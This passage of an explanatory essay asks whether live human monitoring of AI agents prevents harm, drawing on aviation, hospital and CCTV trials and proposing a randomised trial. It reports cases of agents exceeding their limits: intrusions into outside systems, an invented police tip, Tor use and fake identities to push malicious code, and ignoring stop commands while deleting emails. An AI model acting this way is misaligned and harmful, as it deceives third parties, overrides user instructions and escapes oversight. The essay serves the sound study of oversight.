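These figures don't measure how often people read logs, because internal detection includes alerts from security software. They also cover only intrusions that someone discovered and Mandiant investigated, so the median excludes any that went unnoticed.

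### How airlines read every flight's records

Airlines have a better system for handling more records than anyone could read. In flight-data monitoring, recorders on the aircraft store hundreds of measurements. After the flight, the airline's software compares them with preset limits and flags events such as a descent that was too steep near the ground or an unusually hard landing. An analyst then checks whether the event was real. If it was, a trusted colleague, often from the pilots' union, may talk to the crew in confidence. International standards require these programmes for aircraft heavier than 27 tonnes, though US airlines take part voluntarily.

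The software checks all the data and sends only the exceptions to people whose job is to follow up on each one. Nobody had that job for Knight's emails or Uber's videos. The airline can also look for patterns across thousands of flights, such as an airport where many crews approach too fast.

A 2014 crash showed what can happen when an operator stores flight data but doesn't analyse it this way. In Bedford, Massachusetts, the crew of a Gulfstream business jet tried to take off with the flight controls locked, and all seven people on board died. A complete check of the controls would have revealed the problem. Investigators found from the jet's recorder that the same pilots had skipped the complete check before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

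The National Business Aviation Association then examined records from nearly 144,000 flights by other business aircraft. Crews had skipped the check or done only part of it on about 18% of them, roughly a fifth of the Bedford crew's rate. The investigation explained one crash, but finding out how common the habit was required records from ordinary flights.

This method is harder to apply to AI agents. Flights have standard phases, and engineers can agree on what a safe landing looks like. An agent's log may describe a web search, a spreadsheet and an email in ordinary language, and the same action can be harmless in one task and disastrous in another. Software can still flag events that should be rare in any task, such as a connection to a computer outside the test environment.

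### How people noticed what AI agents had done

Several incidents in 2026 showed whether AI developers and government evaluators would notice their own agents misbehaving. All of them happened during tests in which nobody watched each run as an ordinary user might.

| Incident | When it happened | When and how people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August, while Anthropic was collecting logs for an outside reviewer |
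| Intrusions by three other Claude models | From April 2026 | 24 July, in a review of stored logs |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September, in Anthropic's test logs |
| Agents targeting real people in a UK government test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | 28 July, after an alert about network traffic |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during tests of hacking ability, because a configuration error had connected the tests to the internet. Anthropic began checking its logs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident, and had identified three cases by the next day. The evidence had been in storage for up to three months before anyone looked for it. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not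 noticed the intrusions.

Anthropic accepts that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But people could not realistically have done this monitoring, because only six of the 141,006 runs involved an intrusion, or about one in 23,500. Mackworth's participants became less accurate within an hour, even though they had something to detect every few minutes.

Searching the logs was not completely reliable either. Anthropic's first search, which used AI agents, missed a set of logs containing the January intrusion. Anthropic found them in August only because it was preparing material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then searched about 481 million logs, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Software picked out 9.2 million logs with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses,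 and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known intrusions again and nothing else as serious.

This is much like flight-data monitoring, except that an AI model also did most of the follow-up. Spending one minute on each of those 9.2 million logs would take a person about 77 working years. The method therefore depends heavily on how well Claude recognises misconduct by other Claude models. If it consistently overlooks a problem, reading more logs would not reveal it.

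The false police tip went unnoticed for longer than the UK incident, although it was a single, simple action. During an automated test on randomly chosen web pages, Claude Haiku 4.5 invented a witness account and submitted it through a police form about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that this happened at 11:27 pm on 18 July, and that Anthropic discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police nine days after that, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

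Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found Claude's false tip to the police in its own test logs. The police also had a record of the tip but did not know until Anthropic contacted them. They then found it marked as spam, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The spam filter kept the tip from detectives and probably also made the police department less likely to notice where it came from.

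On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed the tip and other actions on real websites, some run by government agencies, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The company judged their effects minimal. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic has turned off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

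The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed its incident much sooner. On the morning of 28 July, its security software detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They found that an agent had tried to get malicious code into a public software project. Over the following days, they reviewed all 122 runs and identified 19 unsanctioned actions across ten runs, the earliest on 25 July.

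The quick response shows how useful an alert can be when its recipients know how to act on it, but this alert came partly by luck. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the website that hosted the project, and the security software flagged the unusual traffic, not the attempted deception. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. If the agent had done the same things over an ordinary connection, it might have gone unnoticed until an outsider complained.

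Both organisations responded by adding software that monitors agents in real time, without requiring a person to watch continuously. AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block actions outside the task. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic has built a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

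### An owner who saw it happening

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, posted on X that she had watched an agent cause damage and tried to stop it, which no one did in the incidents above. She had asked the agent, which was built with the open-source program OpenClaw and ran on her home computer, to suggest what to do with the emails in her inbox and to take no action until she approved. It started deleting emails anyway.

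Yue followed this on her phone and repeatedly told the agent to stop, but it kept deleting. She had to run to the computer to end the program. She thought the agent had lost her original instruction when it condensed the conversation to make room for more text.

This is one person's account, but it is unusually clear about what failed. She was watching the agent live, understood the problem and intervened within moments, but her messages had no immediate effect because they relied on the agent to read and obey them. Ending the program did not require the agent to comply. When an agent works this quickly, a live view on a phone is of limited use unless the phone can also stop the agent without its cooperation.

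### Failures that never reach an investigator

The incident with Yue's emails became news because she couldn't stop the agent in time. If her first message had stopped it, there would probably have been no public record. This makes case reports a poor way to judge whether watching agents in real time works.

Suppose 2,000 agent runs go badly wrong, and operators are watching half of them. They stop 600 of the 1,000 failures they watch in time, while the 1,000 unwatched failures all cause damage. Investigators then have 1,400 cases, including 400 in which someone was watching but didn't prevent the damage. Anyone who read only the case reports could conclude that live monitoring was useless, although it had prevented 600 accidents.

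Case reports can't show how often failures happen either, because they leave out the runs in which nothing went wrong. The NTSB's findings on one driver in Tempe don't show what share of Uber's test drivers looked at their phones. Uber could have estimated that share by reviewing a random sample of its videos. AISI's figure of ten runs in 122 is more informative because AISI counted every run, but it applies to one difficult hacking test with the usual safeguards off.

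Investigators do occasionally record a success. In the UK incident, a volunteer who maintained the targeted software project refused the agent's malicious code, even after the agent created fake identities to press for its approval. The refusal was recorded because AISI was already investigating the agent's other actions.

In aviation, NASA has collected such cases since 1976 through a confidential system in which pilots and controllers report close calls, including mistakes that someone caught in time. The reports are voluntary, so they don't show how often close calls happen, but they describe dangers that didn't cause an accident. Developers of AI agents could start with the interrupts in their usage records and ask users what they had seen. To count an interrupt as a prevented failure, they would also need to know what the agent would have done next, perhaps by letting a copy of the run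 continue in a simulated environment.

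## Trials that hide live data from some supervisors, and what one would show about AI agents

Researchers can measure what live monitoring prevents by hiding the live view from some operators at random and comparing the outcomes. None of the experiments on people overseeing AI agents did this, but medical researchers have done it for about 20 years, because hospitals can attach a monitor to almost any patient and want to know whether it improves care.

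### Recording everyone and showing only some

In these trials, researchers record the same data in every group but randomly choose which staff see it live. Recording everyone matters as much as the random assignment. If only the watched patients wore monitors, researchers would find more problems among them simply from having more data on them.

*Continuous vs Intermittent Postoperative Vital Sign Monitoring* (Khanna, O’Connell and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on two surgical wards in North Carolina, where nurses took vital signs every four hours. In an earlier study at another hospital, nurses on the same schedule missed more than 90% of the episodes in which a patient's blood oxygen stayed below 90% for an hour.

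All the patients wore a wrist monitor. On one ward, the researchers covered the wrist displays, turned off the screens at the nursing station and disabled the alarms, except those for extreme values, such as an oxygen level below 80%, so that staff would still know about an emergency. On the other, nurses could see the readings and received alerts on their phones. If the patient's nurse didn't respond, the alert went to other nurses and then to the unit manager. The wards swapped setups roughly every four weeks for a year.

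The analysis covered 798 patients at higher risk of heart problems. In the first 48 hours, the median patient spent 71 minutes with low oxygen when nurses could see the data and 104 minutes when they couldn't. After adjusting for differences between patients, Khanna and colleagues estimated a 14% reduction (95% interval 5% to 22%). Time with low blood pressure or a fast heart rate did not fall significantly.

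In a Danish trial with a similar design, 400 surgical patients wore monitors, and staff saw the data and alarms for only one group, according to the trial's registration entry, Rigshospitalet's *Continuous Wireless Monitoring of Vital Signs and Automated Alerts*. Khanna and colleagues report that visible data cut the time patients spent with oxygen saturation below 88% by an average of 47 minutes a day. They suggest that the Danish staff may have benefited from software that helped interpret the readings and displayed them on mobile devices.

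It is harder to show that live data prevents serious harm. In North Carolina, 21 patients in the visible group and 31 in the hidden group went to intensive care. Four patients in the visible group and seven in the hidden group died. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Khanna and colleagues estimate that the trial was at least ten times too small to show whether live data prevents these outcomes. They also say it is unclear whether 30 fewer minutes of low oxygen makes any difference to a patient.

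Older trials compared continuous monitoring with ordinary care. *Non-Invasive Continuous Respiratory Monitoring on General Hospital Wards*, a systematic review, includes a 2006 trial of 402 patients by Watkinson and colleagues. Serious adverse events occurred in 56% of the monitored patients and 58% of the others. In another 2006 trial, by Ochroch and colleagues, 6.7% of monitored patients and 8.5% of the others went to intensive care. Chance could explain both differences.

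In *Wearable Continuous Vital Sign Monitoring Study (WARD-AMS) to Detect Clinical Deterioration*, Syan, Joshi and colleagues (2025) cite a pooled analysis of randomised trials with the same pattern. The odds of death were 5% lower with continuous monitoring and the odds of a major complication were 29% lower, but neither result was statistically significant. Studies without random assignment have been more favourable to continuous monitoring. Hospitals that buy monitors may improve other things at the same time, so randomised trials are better at isolating the effect of monitoring.

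### More action without better results

An operator who sees live data may act differently without changing the outcome, so a trial has to measure both the operator's actions and the outcome. The North Carolina researchers had trouble measuring what staff did. Staff started oxygen therapy for about the same share of patients in both groups (55% and 54%), yet patients whose live data was visible to staff spent less time short of oxygen. Khanna and colleagues think nurses probably did small things sooner, such as repositioning a patient or encouraging deep breaths, but they couldn't check because nurses did not document their responses well enough.

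A pilot trial with 150 surgical patients had the opposite result. Nurses intervened 49 times when the data was visible and 30 times when it was hidden, but the time patients spent with abnormal vital signs did not differ significantly between the groups. The best estimate was that visible data reduced this time by 28%, with an interval from a 53% reduction to a 10% increase, so the trial was too small to show whether the extra interventions helped.

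Live data changed doctors' prescribing and reduced hospital stays in CHAMPION, a trial with 550 heart failure patients. Every patient had a pressure sensor implanted near the heart, but doctors received the readings for only one group. Doctors made 2,468 medication changes in that group and 1,061 in the other, according to *An Era of Digital Healthcare*. *Transcatheter Implantable Devices to Monitoring of Elevated Left Atrial Pressures* reports 37% fewer hospital stays for heart failure in the group with shared readings over an average of 15 months. *Cardiac implantable electronic devices in heart failure* gives reductions of 37% for the first six months and 33% for the whole randomised period.

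The sensors sent readings once a day, which still counts as real-time monitoring because doctors could adjust a drug before the patient needed to be hospitalized. Checking once a day on an AI agent that finishes its task in 45 seconds would be post hoc review.

An earlier trial of a similar sensor, COMPASS-HF, found no significant benefit. *Remote pulmonary artery pressure‐guided management of patients with heart failure*, a consensus statement by specialists, attributes this partly to vague instructions that gave doctors no target pressures to aim for. The readings helped only when doctors changed the treatment. A later trial of the CHAMPION sensor, GUIDE-HF, also found no significant benefit overall.

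The largest trials with hidden data took place in delivery rooms. In *Fetal Pulse Oximetry and Cesarean Delivery*, Bloom, Spong and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 5,341 women in labour to an "open" or a "masked" display of the baby's oxygen level. Doctors performed caesareans in 26.3% of births when they could see the display and 27.5% when they couldn't, according to HealthDay's *Fetal Oxygen Test Fails to Deliver*.

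A total can stay the same even when behaviour changes. *Association between intrapartum fetal pulse oximetry and adverse perinatal and long-term outcomes* describes a Cochrane review that combined four studies with 4,008 women. With oxygen monitoring, doctors performed 35% fewer caesareans for worrying signs in the baby, but about the same number of caesareans overall. They evidently reacted to the display, then performed more caesareans for other reasons.

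Another trial hid an automated analysis of the baby's heart signal. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Fetal ST Segment and T Wave Analysis in Labor* lists 11,108 participants. The American College of Cardiology's *Intrapartum Fetal ECG ST-Segment Analysis* (2015) reports that the live analysis did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. In both trials, staff already had continuous heart-rate monitoring, so the researchers tested an extra display rather than live monitoring itself.

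These results affected what hospitals bought. According to *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance*, US hospitals abandoned fetal oximetry, and few adopted the heart-signal analysis even though it had shown promise in Europe. Sellers of AI agents have had no comparable reason to drop or redesign a live view.

### Benefits for people who use the display

People with diabetes choose whether to wear a glucose sensor, much as users choose whether to open a live view, whereas hospital staff have to be on the ward anyway. *Continuous glucose monitoring and intensive treatment of type 1 diabetes* (2008), a trial known as JDRF, compared patients given a continuous monitor with patients using ordinary blood glucose meters, 322 in total. The outcome was glycated haemoglobin, a measure of average blood sugar over the previous few months.

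| Age | Wore the sensor at least six days a week | Change compared with ordinary meters |
|---|---|---|
| 25 or older | 83% | −0.53 points |
| 15 to 24 | 30% | +0.08 points (not significant) |
| 8 to 14 | 50% | −0.13 points (not significant) |

The benefit was greater where people wore the device more often. This doesn't prove that wearing it more would have helped the younger groups, because the researchers did not assign how often anyone wore it. People who wear a sensor every day may also be more careful about food and insulin. However, a later randomised trial found a benefit in adolescents and young adults, according to *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*, so age itself was not the obstacle.

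The JDRF trial compared two devices rather than visible and hidden readings. *Impact of flash glucose monitoring on hypoglycaemia in adults* is more useful here because participants first wore a sensor whose readings they could not see. Many of the reductions in dangerously low blood sugar came as soon as the researchers unmasked the readings, even though participants had received no face-to-face training. A display can evidently work quickly when its users care about the outcome, understand the number and can act on it by eating something. Someone watching an agent edit unfamiliar code may care about the outcome but neither understand what they see nor be able to act on it.

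### Cameras that someone watches

City surveillance cameras allow a comparison between events that are watched live and events that are only recorded. Installing police-monitored cameras in Newark, New Jersey, did not significantly change most measures of crime, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of programme evaluations. Each operator monitored many cameras, and operators' reports joined the same police queue as other calls.

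In a 2019 review of 40 years of research, Eric Piza and colleagues found that camera schemes with active monitoring reduced crime more than passive ones. Operators who detect incidents in real time may be able to send police, Piza says in Security World Market's *CCTV can be effective in more settings than previously thought*. But cities chose whether to pay for active monitoring, and those that did may have differed in other ways.

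In the Newark trial, researchers dealt with this problem by sorting 38 camera schemes into pairs with similar numbers of calls about violence, disorder and drugs, then randomly choosing some of the schemes for extra monitoring. Over 40 four-hour shifts, an additional operator watched those cameras, and two patrol cars responded only to what that operator reported. Violent crime and disorder fell significantly compared with the other schemes, while drug activity changed much less.

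The trial changed both the monitoring and the police response, so it can't show what the extra operator would have achieved without the patrol cars. For an AI agent, the equivalent of a waiting patrol car is a stop button that works immediately. Summer Yue's messages to the agent deleting her emails were more like police calls waiting in a queue, because they didn't stop it immediately.

### Displays bundled with alerts

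The trials on surgical wards hid data effectively, but nurses in the visible groups had both a display they could look at and alerts that reached them when they weren't looking. The results can't show whether the display or the alerts reduced the time patients spent with low oxygen.

The alerts probably mattered. *Adaptive threshold-based alarm strategies for continuous vital signs monitoring* argues that active alarms are crucial on ordinary wards, because each nurse has more patients than in intensive care and less training in critical care. But simple thresholds can produce more than 100 alerts per patient per day, too many to investigate. Ignoring sensor errors and brief deviations reduced the number to about 19 in one set of recordings. In the 150-patient pilot, researchers chose much stricter thresholds. Nurses received fewer than one alert per patient every two days and considered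 82% of the alerts useful.

Alerts alone have also failed to change outcomes. In *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, software identified 571 deteriorating patients on eight hospital units and either alerted a rapid response team or hid the alert. Of the patients whose alerts reached the team, 17.8% went to intensive care, compared with 18.2% of those whose alerts were hidden. Transfer to intensive care is an ambiguous measure, because a good alert could send one patient there sooner and save another from needing it.

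Syan and colleagues designed a trial of 200 patients in London to measure the time from the first sign of deterioration to the first response. They finished recruiting in December 2025. Their plan to time each response from the sensor's record would work well in a trial of AI agents, but two other features of the design would not.

Staff can end the measured response time by acknowledging an alarm, which is impossible in the group without alarms. They could therefore appear to respond faster in the alarm group even if its patients received treatment no sooner. The researchers also assigned individual patients to the groups, so the same nurses care for both. If alarms draw a nurse away from patients in the group without alarms, the gap between the groups will widen without any benefit to the ward as a whole.

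### Four groups of operators

A trial for AI agents would need to separate the effect of the live view from that of the alerts and find out whether low use is the main obstacle. It could do this with four groups.

| Group | What the operator has during a run | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Logs only | A notice that the agent is running | Baseline |
| Live view available | A live view that the operator may open | Tests whether offering a view helps |
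| Live view with alerts | The same view, plus alerts about suspicious actions | Tests what alerts add |
| Required presence | The same view, but the agent pauses if the operator leaves | Tests whether more viewing helps |

All four groups should have the same agent, approval prompts and stop button, and everyone should receive the full log after the run. If the stop button appeared only in the live view, the logs-only group would lose the button as well as the view. Software should also block catastrophic actions in every group, just as the hidden monitors in North Carolina still warned of extreme readings.

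The researchers should assign whole people, rather than individual runs, to the groups. A user who could see live data from only one of two agents might neglect the other, as nurses might neglect patients without alarms. The trial should also last at least a month. In two of the three groups of Volvo drivers, distraction while using the automation rose only after the first two weeks, so a one-day experiment could make live monitoring look much better than it is.

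Serious failures are too rare for researchers to wait for them. In Anthropic's security tests, about one run in 23,500 involved an intrusion, and at that rate it would take 4.4 million runs to collect 187 cases in one group. Researchers could plant faults instead. For example, an agent told to update one client's invoices could open another client's folder and start overwriting the files there. The files would be copies, so the user would lose nothing, and the researchers would know exactly when the fault began.

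Some faults should finish within seconds and others last ten minutes, because a live view can help only if the operator has time to react. Some should leave the final output looking correct, so that only the live view or the log reveals them. The faults should be uncommon, since people look harder when they expect problems. With one fault in 50 runs, someone who starts 30 runs each working day would encounter about three a week.

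The researchers should have ordinary detection software examine the runs and generate the alerts, even though it will miss some faults and raise some false alarms. If they wrote a perfect alert for each fault, the trial would test alerts that no company can provide.

### What to measure

The trial should record how often operators open the live view and whether it is open when a fault begins. The catch rate should count only faults that an operator stops before the damage is complete. The trial should separately count faults that operators find in the log afterwards, because people who watched a run may feel less need to review its log. A live view that helped operators catch 10 faults during runs but led them to overlook 15 in the logs could leave them worse off.

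Researchers should measure time to stop from the start of the fault to when the agent stops, not to when someone acknowledges an alert. The analysis also has to include faults that nobody stopped. Suppose one group stops 10 of 100 faults after an average of 20 seconds, and another stops 60 of 100 after an average of 50 seconds. If the researchers average only the successful stops, the first group looks faster, even though it failed to stop 90 faults.

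False stops are interrupts in runs that would have gone well. By continuing a simulated copy of each interrupted run, researchers could identify false stops and estimate the harm avoided, such as the number of files the agent would have overwritten. The calculation should also include the time operators spend watching and recovering from false stops. If a group spends 40 hours watching and saves ten hours of repair work, live monitoring has taken 30 hours more than it saved.

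The main comparison should keep all supervisors in their randomly assigned groups, even those who never open the live view. Comparing only the supervisors who watched would repeat the problem with glucose sensors, since people who watch may be more careful anyway.

### How many people the trial needs

Suppose operators in the logs-only group catch 13.6% of planted faults through approval prompts, the same rate as Anthropic's paid testers, and a live view raises this to 25%. Each person encounters one fault. The researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference (the trial's power) and accept a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. The number needed in each group is

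n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.136, p₂ is 0.25 and p̄ is their average, 0.193. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. The top of the fraction is about 2.43 and the bottom is 0.013, so the trial needs about 187 people per group.

This assumes that everyone opens the view. If only one person in five does, the other four still catch 13.6%, so the average gain shrinks from 11.4 percentage points to 2.3. Because the formula divides by the square of the gain, the trial must be about 20 times as large.

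| Share who open the live view | Average catch rate with a view available | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25.0% | 187 |
| 50% | 19.3% | about 660 |
| 20% | 15.9% | about 3,800 |

A trial with 187 people per group would have only about a one in ten chance of detecting the smaller gain. If it found no gain, a company could not conclude that the view was useless. Recording how often people open the view would be a sensible first step, since it requires no planted faults and could show how large the trial has to be.

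Comparing three groups with the logs-only group also creates three chances of a false positive. If the researchers divide the 5% risk equally among the comparisons, the smallest trial grows from 187 to about 250 people per group, or 1,000 in total. Anthropic's experiment had 1,053 testers, so a trial of that size is realistic. Only a company with many users could easily run the version in which few people open the view.

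Planting several faults for each person would reduce the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of faults, because some people are consistently more careful than others. If each person encountered ten faults and the correlation between each person's results was 0.3, the ten would provide as much information as about 2.7 independent faults, and the trial would need about 1,400 people per group instead of 3,800. More faults would also make people more suspicious, so it would be better to lengthen the trial than to raise the fault rate.

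The researchers can still estimate how much the view helps those who open it. If offering the view raises the catch rate by 2.28 points and 20% of people open it, the gain among those people is 2.28/0.2 = 11.4 points. This holds only if offering the view has no effect on people who don't open it. It might affect them if they answer prompts less carefully because they assume they could always look.

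### Results that would overturn or support the assumption

The product promises and, to some extent, the EU's AI Act rest on the assumption that a person who can watch an agent and stop it will prevent harm. Before the trial begins, the researchers should decide how small a benefit would be too small to matter. If the results ruled out any benefit larger than that, they would cast serious doubt on the assumption.

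If people with a live view rarely opened it, the failure would be at the second step between having a view available and changing an outcome. Improving the display would do little because people would rarely see it, so companies would do better to invest in alerts and in checks before an action runs. Regulators should ask for records of a dashboard's use rather than accept its existence as proof of monitoring, since a dashboard that people rarely open would have little effect.

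Operators might open the live view but stop no more faults than the logs-only group, perhaps because they look away at the wrong moment or don't understand what they see. The required-presence group would help separate these explanations. If more viewing raised the catch rate, attention would be part of the problem. If operators kept the view in front of them and still missed slow, visible faults, the company should redesign the display or train people to read it rather than require them to watch longer.

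Operators could also intervene more without reducing harm. They might stop runs that were going well, as doctors can treat patients who don't need it, or stop bad runs after the damage is done. If many stops were unnecessary, the display would need to show clearer evidence. If stops came too late, the system would need to require approval before the action, delay the action so the user can cancel it, or offer a faster way to halt the agent. Rules would then need to go beyond requiring a stop button, by specifying how quickly a stop must take effect and making companies test it.

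The strongest support for the assumption would be a lasting reduction in harm in the group of supervisors who could open the live view but didn't have to. They would open it often enough to stop more faults in time, cause few false stops, and gain enough to justify the time they spent. Companies would then have good reason to make live views standard, and regulators could reasonably require them for similar tasks, though a benefit for booking appointments would not establish one for screening job applicants.

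A benefit only in the alert group would be evidence that human intervention helps, but not that people keep watch. The person would depend on software to notice the problem, so rules should cover how many faults the software misses, how many false alarms it raises and who must respond. If only required presence helped, that would justify something like OpenAI's old watch mode for tasks where preventing a mistake matters more than saving the operator's time. Requiring it for every 45-second task would remove much of the reason to use an agent.
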